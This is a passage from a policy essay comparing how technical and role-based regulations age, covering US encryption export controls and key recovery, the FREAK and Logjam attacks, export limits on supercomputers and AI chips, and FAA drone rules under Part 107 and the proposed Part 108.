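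Later versions changed who held the keys. In 1994 the administration proposed private "trusted third parties", and in 1996 it replaced the term "key escrow" with "key recovery", partly because people associated escrow with the government holding keys. Some organisations could now hold their own spare keys. Under the 1996 rule, a company could export a key-recovery product of any key length once the Bureau of Export Administration had approved the recovery agent and its security arrangements. Products also qualified if officials with legal authority could read the messages without the user's help or knowledge. The rule therefore restricted exports by a technical measure, key length, but included a role-based exception.

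Buyers had little reason to want key recovery for their communications. A business that encrypts its files may well want a spare key, because losing the only key makes the records unreadable. But someone who loses the key to a phone call can call again, so a spare key to a call is useful almost exclusively to investigators. Foreign customers had even less reason to choose a product that the American government could open. A group of prominent cryptographers also warned in 1997 that a large store of spare keys would be an attractive target for thieves.

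FBI Director Louis Freeh asked the Senate in September 1997 to make key recovery compulsory in the United States, but Vice President Gore said that was not the administration's policy. Key recovery therefore remained something companies offered in exchange for permission to export, and they had less reason to offer it as permission became easier to get. Commerce Secretary William Daley called the policy's implementation a failure in 1998, and the January 2000 rule removed most of the remaining incentive. The special treatment for key-recovery products stayed in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008), the renamed export office, deleted it as "obsolete".

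Few people wanted key recovery to begin with, so it is doubtful that it aged. Phrases like "key recovery agent" and "proper legal authority" are as clear now as they were in 1996. However, the scheme assumed that an agent would have a key to keep, and that assumption has become less safe. Many products now create a new key for each connection and then discard it, so an agent has no key to keep unless the product's designers arrange to send a copy.

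### Exemptions by type of customer

Officials also made exceptions for particular customers. By 1996 banks could get products of any strength for money transactions, and the State Department generally licensed strong encryption for internal use by American-controlled firms abroad. The 1998 changes extended similar treatment to insurers, health organisations and online merchants. The definitions soon became fiddly. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, hospitals qualified but drug manufacturers didn't, and a foreign online merchant that also sold weapons qualified except for its weapons unit.

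The January 2000 rule absorbed the exemptions for banks, health organisations and merchants into its general permission for private customers. The exemption for American subsidiaries is still in force and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC*, covers internal use wherever the subsidiary is. It has outlasted both the 40-bit and the 56-bit limits on ordinary exports because it depends on who owns the company, which faster computers don't change.

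These exemptions depend on what sort of organisation the customer is, not on who has authority over a decision, so they are closer to company-based rules than to strictly role-based ones. The same is true of the distinction between governments and everyone else, which has also lasted. In January 2000 companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail encryption to foreign governments. Later that year the US dropped the distinction for the European Union and eight other countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *When a license is required* still lists government users elsewhere who need licences for certain products. If the aim is to keep reading foreign governments' messages, a rule about governments probably fits it better than any limit on key length.

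Customer-based rules are harder to enforce for software sold online than for physical devices, whose sellers at least have a delivery address. In comments that the Commerce Department collected for the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), BMC Engineering argued that the control was unenforceable for internet sales because the seller can't verify who the customer is.

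### FREAK and Logjam

The old export limits caused damage long after the government dropped them. In the 1990s the makers of web software added weak "export-grade" encryption so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers. Nobody needed it after 2000, but many server operators never turned it off.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit public key. Because of a bug, several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted the weak key although they had requested a strong one. The researchers found the matching private key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker who had broken it once could impersonate the site repeatedly. The National Security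 Agency's public website was vulnerable.

Two months later, researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of agreeing keys, the Diffie–Hellman method. It exploited a flaw in the protocol that browsers and servers use to set up a secure connection, so it didn't need a browser bug. Most of the vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could spend a week on calculations for that number and then break individual connections in about a minute.

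Both attacks exploited the 512-bit limit on key exchange, which had drawn much less public debate than the 40-bit limit. They exposed American users as well as foreign ones. The government had repealed the limit easily, but thousands of operators then had to remove the weak code from their systems. Key recovery might have required a similar cleanup if companies had adopted it widely, since somebody would have had to find and destroy the stored keys.

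### Key length and actual strength

The export rules still use key lengths. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length*, the main encryption category covers ordinary ciphers with keys over 56 bits, public-key methods such as RSA with numbers over 512 bits, and elliptic-curve methods over 112 bits. The modern federal standard, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits, so the category now includes nearly all the encryption people would want to buy. This does little harm, because exporters can ship most of these products under an exception, without an individual licence.

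The regulation refers to 56 bits "or equivalent", and the accompanying note defines equivalence by other fixed key lengths, not by strength. Converting between key lengths for different kinds of encryption is difficult. *New RSA number factored*, a blog post about Eric Lu's factoring of an 862-bit RSA number in September 2026, put the strength of an RSA key that long at about 74 bits of ordinary encryption. Better mathematics can also change the conversion, so a regulator who fixes it in law may have to revisit it.

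A recent example is HAWK, a method of producing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers, and in May 2026 NIST picked it as one of nine candidates for the third round of its search for new signature standards. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. It exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had used before.

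The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, although the length of the keys did not change. Anthropic's code would need about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Larger versions remain impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the lost strength. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and the cryptographer Matthew Green argues on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that larger keys would make the scheme much harder to justify.

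The export limits never affected HAWK. Nobody had deployed it, and the old American limits applied to encryption for secrecy, while products that only verified identity could be exported freely. HAWK is relevant to how a key-length rule goes out of date. Computers get faster fairly steadily, so officials in 1992 could have written in a schedule that added a bit every year or two, but they couldn't have scheduled an adjustment for a mathematical discovery.

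### Which parts aged

The 40-bit limit had the worst coverage. By 1997 a student could break the products that were free to leave, while the products that needed a licence included ones that ordinary businesses would want for online payments. A gap between the two groups could exist only while governments had far more computing power than criminals. Still, the limit may have achieved some of the delay that intelligence officials wanted, because it kept strong encryption out of much American software for several years. The exemption for subsidiaries kept its coverage throughout.

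Key-length limits such as "forty bits" were never ambiguous, whereas officials had to keep adding definitions for the types of customer they favoured, such as whether an insurer counted as a financial institution. "Key recovery" was also ambiguous, though less obviously, because it covered arrangements as different as two government agencies each holding half a key and a company keeping its own.

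The role-based key-recovery scheme needed about as much revision as the key-length limit, and both needed a lot. The government raised the main key-length limit in 1996, dropped its key-recovery condition in 1998 and abandoned the limit in 2000. In the same years it repeatedly raised its export limits on fast computers. It also redesigned key recovery in 1994 and 1996 and loosened it again in 1998. Better code-breaking kept undermining the key-length limit, whereas officials kept rewriting the key-recovery rules because companies and their customers objected to them.

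Key length was also the easiest thing to check, since the State Department could test a product with one sample message. But that test showed only that the vendor had used an approved cipher properly. A regulator who wanted to know how strong the cipher was had to trust that cryptographers had not missed any weaknesses.

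## Export limits on fast computers and AI chips

The Clinton administration raised its export limit on fast computers even more often than its limit on encryption keys. Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so the United States requires companies to get a licence before exporting the most powerful ones to certain countries. Until 2006 the regulations measured power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the score from the machine's design, using a formula that combined the speeds of its processors and adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. The score was a theoretical maximum, and real programs usually ran much slower.

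### Seven increases in eight years

The limits below applied to exports to countries such as China, India and Russia. The first two are the scores at which the rules treated a machine as a supercomputer. Between 1996 and 2000, military buyers faced a lower limit than civilian ones.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
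| October 1995 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | 1.3 and 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | 3.3 and 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | 1.9 and 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both | 2.2 and 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The export limit rose nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office. Five of the seven increases came within thirty months, because ordinary computers kept reaching the limit. In 1999 Apple ran a television ad boasting that the government had classed its new desktop computer as a weapon.

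The last increase, however, seems to have come too early. President Bush's report to Congress predicted that servers scoring about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them by May. The prediction came from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the change, and Commerce officials said they lacked the resources to do a proper study of their own. The old limits also weren't costing companies many sales. In 2001 they applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15.

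Defense officials told GAO that they had based the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and what the administration thought it could control, not on what a foreign military could do with the machines. According to Defense Department figures, computers at or below that limit could handle 98% of the department's military computing. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. The limit had therefore come to separate common computers from rare ones, and most of the dangerous uses were possible on computers it permitted.

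### Clusters and the 2006 formula

GAO reported that by 2002 neither industry nor government considered MTOPS a valid measure of performance. Processor designs had changed so much that the scores ranked computers badly, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office. The scores were also hard to calculate.

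A bigger problem was that the limit applied to single machines, so a buyer could link many slower, unrestricted ones into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report from December 2000, called the control system ineffective for this reason. The State Department went further in 2002, saying the government could no longer control fast computing at all, which would mean that no limit could have worked. But a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster didn't match a stand-alone machine, and GAO added that home-made clusters were laborious to run. If Defense was right, raising the limit gave buyers computing power they had struggled to build themselves.

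Both may have been right, but about different uses. Computers in a cluster exchange data over slow connections. This greatly slows simulating an explosion, where each part of the calculation depends on its neighbours, but hardly affects trying encryption keys, since each machine can work through its own share.

Congress had made the limit easier to raise than the unit it was measured in was to replace. Under a 1998 law, the president could raise the limit after sending Congress a justification, but the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing MTOPS would take a new statute. GAO had asked for better measures and later reported that the agencies had studied a few alternatives and planned no further work. The United States switched in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on a new formula.

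The new measure, adjusted peak performance, multiplies each processor's top speed at 64-bit calculations, in trillions a second, by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of purpose-built supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. A machine with a top speed of 2.5 trillion calculations a second therefore scored 2.25 with vector processors and 0.75, the first limit, with ordinary ones. The formula was easier to calculate, and it directed the control at specialised machines that officials thought they could still track, instead of clusters of ordinary machines.

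The limit still went out of date under the new formula, and by 2021 it had risen to 70, about 93 times the original. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also found that the government's case for the first limit under the formula, like its cases for older limits, did not fully meet the 1998 law's requirements. The formula counted only 64-bit calculations, which scientific simulations need, so it missed the next important kind of computer. AI software mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but fewer than 10 trillion 64-bit ones, so it scored far below 70.

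### Chips designed to fit the limit

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it was processing. The other was an interconnect speed, or rate of data exchange with other chips, of 600 gigabytes a second. The second limit was meant to stop buyers from joining chips into a large training system, since developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep sharing results.

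The A100 scored 4,992 and had an interconnect speed of 600, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400. It then did the same to its newer H100, and the resulting H800 could go to China without a licence although its processing score was more than three times the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

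BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the interconnect test and made the processing score, now called total processing performance or TPP, sufficient by itself. Nvidia's H200 is an example. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the chip does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

That is more than three times the limit of 4,800. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the number of bits keeps the score roughly the same whichever precision the maker quotes.

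The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones that were just as efficient. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density reached 5.92, and a lower band covered some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. The H200's processor, at about 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.4.

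Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It clearly fitted the limits, but Nvidia had to give up much more performance to meet them this time. The H800 had kept the H100's full processing speed, while the H20 had about 15% of it. A company that designs to a limit gives up whatever the limit measures, so if the measure is a good one, the company is simply complying.

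TPP was a good measure of a chip's value for training but a poorer one of its value for running a trained model. A model has to read its parameters from memory to write each word or part of a word, and memory speed often limits how fast it can do this. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed. The government relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The technology had not changed between April and July, so the reversal was not a case of a rule ageing.

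In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The rule kept the 2023 licence limits but changed how officials review applications for China. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but now decide case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of 20,800. BIS apparently set the new limits to fit these two chips, which were already on sale, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit an existing limit.

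Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the change in a BIS (2026) press release by saying that export controls should evolve with technology. His argument has some merit, because Nvidia had released a faster generation of chips since launching the H200 in late 2023. But the fee suggests that commercial bargaining was at least part of the reason for the change.

### Controls on buyers and uses

The same regulations contain controls that depend on the buyer or the purpose rather than the computer's speed. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need licences for American goods, and other provisions cover military buyers and uses such as building nuclear weapons. A seller generally breaks these rules only if it knows, or has good reason to know, who the buyer is or what the goods are for. Like the encryption exemptions for particular customers, these controls are only loosely role-based.

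The 1990s rules relied on exporters to judge their own customers. A civilian in Russia could buy, without a licence, a faster computer than the Russian military could, so the seller had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. In 1997, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, several computers went without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then made exporters notify the Commerce Department before such sales so that officials could check the buyer. Three years later the government dropped the separate civilian and military limits.

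Today a restricted buyer can use resellers or set up a company whose name isn't on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to firms at least 50% owned by listed companies, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains. BIS reopened the loophole in November by suspending the rule for diplomatic reasons, after trade talks with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were another weak point. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to them requires a licence, but Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may already have let some of them buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Trump administration officials dispute that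 there was a gap.

Remote access is the clearest case of technology overtaking these controls. They restricted exports, and for a long time a company generally had to take delivery of a fast computer to use it. With cloud computing, a company in China can rent chips that stay in Malaysia. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

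BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows the gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries "a significant volume of computing power". This control also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of resale, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

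"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s. So even a control on customers and uses needed a numerical limit, which will become outdated like the others. As chips improve, it will take fewer of them to reach the limit, and as developers learn to train models with less computation, a Chinese company will be able to do more without exceeding it.

### The case for regular updating

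A limit that has to change isn't necessarily a bad one. Tax authorities raise allowances for inflation every year, and people don't usually call the allowances obsolete. If someone is responsible for updating a threshold, frequent changes might only show that they are doing their job.

BIS is unusually well equipped to update its export rules. The law lets it change them without first publishing a proposal or taking comments, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day it came out. By contrast, the EU's digital laws typically come up for review every three to five years, if at all. BIS's October 2023 rewrite is the best evidence that updating works, because it removed most of the processing power from the chips that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence.

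But even BIS was slower than the companies. The A800 appeared within weeks of the first rule, and BIS took about a year to respond. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, she would control it the very next day, but Nvidia sold the H20 for much of 2024 before the government intervened. Buyers kept the chips they had bought in the meantime.

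An inflation adjustment also works because there is a price index and everyone agrees on the adjustment's purpose. Export officials had no comparable index of how dangerous a computer was, so in 2002 they set the limit by what was on the market, relying on the industry's word. The 2023 rewrite did better because officials went back to the rule's purpose and changed what it measured as well as the threshold.

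The body that updates the rules can change too. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries, and Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, says the Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. This makes updating quicker, but it also makes it easier to change the limits for reasons unrelated to technology.

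### The four tests

The MTOPS limit had the worst coverage, since by 2002 it allowed the export of machines that could do nearly all of the American military's own computing. The 2023 chip limits covered training much better than running models. The buyer-based controls stayed closest to their purpose, because faster computers don't change whether a buyer is a Russian weapons laboratory. But cloud computing left a large gap in them, and BIS took 17 years from its first opinion to start closing it.

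The numerical limits stayed clear, even when they measured the wrong thing. The wording of the other controls has needed more additions. Regulators had to supplement "export" once people could use a machine without receiving it, and the November rule adds the phrase "linked data centres" for sites that share work as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might count them as a single site.

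Both approaches have needed repeated revision. After rewriting the chip limits in 2023, BIS published another rule to revise and clarify them, and it added controls on high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Over the same period it extended, suspended and clarified its rules on buyers, then wrote the remote-access rule. The buyer-based controls do not seem to have needed fewer rewrites, but the reason was usually that buyers had found a way around the rules, not that the product had improved.

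A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, and the January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment to China. Measuring performance is harder for a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are over the limit unless one of several exceptions applies. Checking a buyer is harder still. In 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 unfinished inspections of exported computers in China, because the Chinese government decided when American officials could visit. There is even less to inspect when customers use the chips remotely, and the data centre has to find out who ultimately owns the company logging in.

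## Drones and self-driving cars under rules written for a pilot or driver

Export officials often couldn't establish who was using a computer, but for most of the twentieth century it was easy to tell who was operating an aeroplane or a car, because the pilot or driver was sitting in it. Governments made that person take a test, told them what to look out for and punished them when they flew or drove badly. A drone has nobody on board, and some drones and cars now travel with nobody steering them, even remotely. Regulators have had to decide what to do with the pilot's or driver's duties when there may be no pilot or driver.

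Drone law also contains technical limits on weight and distance, so it allows a fairly direct comparison between the two kinds of rule.

### Weight limits and eyesight

In 2012 Congress defined a small drone as one weighing less than 55 pounds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted that limit in Part 107, the 2016 regulation that first let American businesses fly drones without individual permission. The EU's rules, which took effect at the end of 2020, set nearly the same limit, 25 kilograms, for flights that need no prior approval. Operators can fly heavier drones, but they have to apply separately. This affects farmers in particular, because a crop-spraying drone can easily weigh more than 55 pounds with a full tank.

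The other important weight is 250 grams. In late 2015 the FAA wanted hobbyists to register their drones, partly because airline pilots kept reporting drones near airports. It asked a task force of manufacturers, retailers and aviation groups which drones were too light to bother with. The task force worked from the harm a falling drone would do. It took 80 joules as the impact energy at which a blow to the head has a 30% chance of killing someone. A 250-gram drone falls at about 25 metres a second, so its energy is

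½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules

The task force then estimated how often this would happen. It assumed that a drone fails once in every 100 hours of flight, over a city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre). It also assumed that a fifth of them are outdoors and unprotected, and that the falling drone covers 0.02 square metres. Multiplying these by the 30% chance of death gives

0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.000000047 deaths an hour

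or about one death in 21 million hours of flight. The FAA accepted the figure and required owners of heavier drones to register. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017, because Congress had barred the FAA from making rules for model aircraft, and Congress restored it that December. The dispute concerned the agency's authority, so it isn't evidence that the number had aged.

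Manufacturers soon designed drones to fit the limit. In 2019 the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, released the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams. Japan's limit at the time was 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there, with a smaller battery that lasted 18 minutes instead of 30. DJI lists the Mini 5 Pro, from 2025, at 249.9 grams, give or take 4, so some presumably exceed the 250-gram limit.

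The limit has worked well for protecting people's heads. DJI made its drones lighter to avoid the rules, and a lighter drone does hurt less, so this resembles Nvidia's H20 chip more than its H800. But the FAA was also worried about airports, and a drone's falling energy has little to do with whether its owner flies it near one. Small drones can now carry a good camera, avoid obstacles by themselves and transmit video over several miles, and the task force's calculation included none of these abilities. The limit still serves its first purpose but has lost much of its coverage for the others. Japan lowered its limit to 100 grams in 2022, and Britain did much the same in January 2026. The EU partly avoided the problem by requiring owners to register any drone with a camera, whatever its weight, unless it is a toy.

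Part 107's third technical limit is distance. The remote pilot or an observer working with them must be able to see the drone throughout the flight with nothing stronger than glasses or contact lenses. The FAA wanted someone to notice an approaching aircraft and get the drone out of its way, and in 2016 a person watching the sky was usually the best way to do that. Delivery companies objected from the start. Flying's *FAA Takes First Crack at Drone Regulations* noted that the restrictions in the 2015 draft made the delivery concepts of the day impossible. The FAA evidently expected to revisit the limit, since it asked for comments on allowing longer flights.

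### One pilot for each drone

Part 107 also requires a remote pilot in command for every flight. This person is directly responsible for the drone, has the final say over what it does, and may not command two drones at once. Remote pilots have to pass a written test on regulations and basic aviation, but not a flying test. The duty is role-based, but whether Part 107 applies depends mainly on a technical feature, the drone's weight.

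Requiring a separate pilot for each drone made sense when people flew drones by hand, but less so as software took over the flying. In a drone light show, one person launches hundreds of drones that follow a programmed pattern, so companies have needed waivers for these shows since 2016. The FAA can waive most of Part 107's limits if the applicant shows that the flight will be safe. In the early years, most waivers were for flying at night, which the FAA began allowing without a waiver in 2021.

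It didn't do the same for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Operators who wanted to inspect a long pipeline had to seek permission for that operation. Delivery companies couldn't get that permission, because Part 107 doesn't let the FAA waive the line-of-sight limit for a business that carries other people's goods for pay. They had to qualify under Part 135, the rules for charter airlines, and then get exemptions from requirements that made no sense for a drone, such as keeping the aircraft's papers on board. The FAA has certified only seven drone operators in this way, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

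*Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025), from the business aviation association NBAA, describes the industry as relying on "a web of waivers and exemptions". These did allow a good deal of flying. The delivery company Zipline passed a million deliveries on four continents by April 2024, some of them under FAA waivers and test programmes, according to the pilots' association AOPA. But the FAA was still approving individual routes in November 2026, when it cleared Skyways to fly a drone from a Shell facility in Louisiana to an oil platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*). The agency has started using AI to process waiver applications faster.

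The drawbacks of this arrangement were most obvious in emergencies. After Hurricane Helene washed away roads in North Carolina in 2024, responders used drones to find survivors and passable routes. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the line-of-sight limit hampered many of the most valuable flights, such as long surveys of flooded highways.

### What Part 108 would change

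In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate regulation, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. A company would apply for a permit for simpler work, or a certificate for larger fleets and heavier drones. The FAA would also have to approve the area where the company intended to fly. The agency would approve the organisation and then mostly leave it to manage its own flights, rather than approve each kind of flight as an exception.

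The company would appoint an operations supervisor, whom the FAA describes as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. American aviation law has long described the pilot in command of a single aircraft in almost the same words. The supervisor would not operate the drones or need an FAA licence, but the company would have to make sure that the person had suitable training or experience.

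Flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. They would need five hours' experience with the model of drone in the past year but, again, no pilot's certificate. Pilot Institute, a training company, compares the job to that of a traditional pilot in command. The comparison fits the coordinators' position but overstates their control, because the proposal would bar joysticks and other manual controls. A coordinator could change the drone's speed, height or direction with a simple command, and the software would handle the rest of the flying.

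An operation might not have a coordinator. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists both posts as requirements for certified operators, but DroneXL (2025), a drone news site that went through the proposal in detail, found that a coordinator is necessary only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. The manufacturer would also set how many drones one coordinator could watch. The number of people in the operation would therefore depend largely on the manufacturer's instructions, which the FAA would have to accept.

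The rest of the pilot's job would go to machines and other companies. Drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, and specialist data providers could coordinate flight paths to keep drones apart. Instead of getting a traditional airworthiness certificate, manufacturers would have to show that each design meets industry standards, after 150 hours of test flights without a failure that made the drone unsafe.

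The FAA reasoned that the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking. A drone has no pilot on board who can take control and who has an obvious interest in landing safely. The agency therefore proposed to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", according to the text quoted by DroneXL.

### A delivery fleet under both regulations

Suppose a company wants to keep 40 grocery-delivery drones in the air over a suburb. Each weighs 50 pounds when loaded, and the manufacturer's instructions allow one coordinator for every ten drones.

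| | Part 107 without waivers | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who mainly answers to the FAA | The remote pilot of each flight | The company |
| People overseeing the 40 flights | 40 certified remote pilots | 4 coordinators and a supervisor, none of them certified |
| How far the drones can go | As far as the pilot or an observer can see | Anywhere in the approved area |
| Largest fleet | No limit | 100 with a permit, no limit with a certificate |
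| Heaviest drone | Under 55 pounds | 55 pounds with a permit, 110 with a certificate |

Part 107 sets no limit on fleet size because a limit is hardly necessary. A company that must hire a pilot for every drone in the air, and keep each drone within sight, is unlikely to run a large delivery business. In practice, the company would operate under Part 135 instead. Under Part 108 it could start with a permit, although the FAA says it would consider, case by case, proposals for one person to fly several drones. Past 100 drones, the company would need a certificate, which requires a formal safety management system and a training programme.

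Suppose one of the drones loses power and lands on someone's car. Under Part 107, the FAA would ask who the pilot in command was and could suspend that person's certificate. Under Part 108, the company would have to keep a record naming the staff assigned to each flight, but those staff would have no certificates to lose. The FAA would act against the company, whose permit covers all 40 drones.

### Objections to the proposal

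Commercial UAV News (2025), an industry publication, complained that assigning responsibility to organisations "as opposed to 'people'" amounts to self-regulation, and compared it to the banking rules that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. That criticism seems overstated, because the FAA would still approve each operator and could withdraw its approval. Airlines have also answered to the FAA as organisations for decades.

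But airline pilots hold licences as well, so airlines have two layers of responsibility where Part 108 would have one. A pilot who could lose a personal licence has a reason to refuse when a manager wants to fly in bad weather. A coordinator with no licence has less reason to refuse, and may also find it harder to prove to another employer that they are qualified. TTD, a federation of American transport unions, objected to the lower standards for key management staff. The organisational model may still be right, but the FAA could have made the company responsible without removing responsibility from individuals.

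A different criticism is that the FAA overestimated how much the human role had shrunk. University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* gives the example of a drone supporting firefighters at a wildfire. It flies a set grid by itself, but an operator keeps adjusting its course because the crew on the ground needs something else. The ban on manual control would fit a delivery drone better than this one. The ban is also technology-specific, although the FAA presented the regulation as performance-based, and it could look odd in ten years if somebody invents a better way to fly drones by hand.

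Part 108 would also add many numerical limits. A drone could weigh at most 1,320 pounds and fly at no more than 100 miles an hour. A permit holder could have 100 aircraft for deliveries, but fewer than 25 for surveying and at most 10 for farming, with separate weight limits for each. The FAA had relied on the pilot's judgment to keep flights safe, and without a pilot it needed other ways to limit the risk. The new regulation would have a weaker role than the old one and many more technical limits to keep up to date.

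Some of the new limits may fit badly as soon as they take effect. The FAA would divide the country into five categories of population density and require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only over the densest category or in busy airspace. CSIS points out that population density indicates how many people a crashing drone might hit, but not how likely the drone is to meet another aircraft. Crop dusters and helicopters often fly low over sparsely populated areas. So the rule could require expensive sensors in places with little air traffic and not in places with a lot of it.

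The most contested provision concerns which aircraft gives way. Existing law requires pilots to keep a lookout to "see and avoid" each other, and drones must yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, drones would yield only to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, usually with a system called ADS-B Out. A pilot without the equipment would have to yield to a small drone that they might not be able to see. The proposal makes exceptions near airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most crowded areas. Owners of old light aircraft argue that drone operators, as newcomers, should bear the cost of avoiding collisions, while some drone companies want more aircraft to carry the equipment. The FAA reopened comments on the issue in January 2026.

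The proposal would also generally admit only drones made in the United States or in countries with a suitable agreement, which critics described to CSIS as a back-door ban on Chinese makers such as DJI. If that provision keeps good drones out, the reason will be where they were made, not a change in technology since the rule was written.

The FAA missed Congress's 2024 deadline for proposing the rule by almost a year, then missed the February 1, 2026 deadline that a June 2025 executive order had set for the final version. The second delay was due more to the right-of-way dispute than to bureaucratic drift, according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on July 10, and it was still there on December 3, four days before the statutory deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Its contents aren't public, so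 the FAA may have changed any of the proposed provisions described above. Meanwhile, drones still fly under a 2016 regulation and its waivers, more than five years after the FAA convened the committee that recommended a replacement.

### The software as driver

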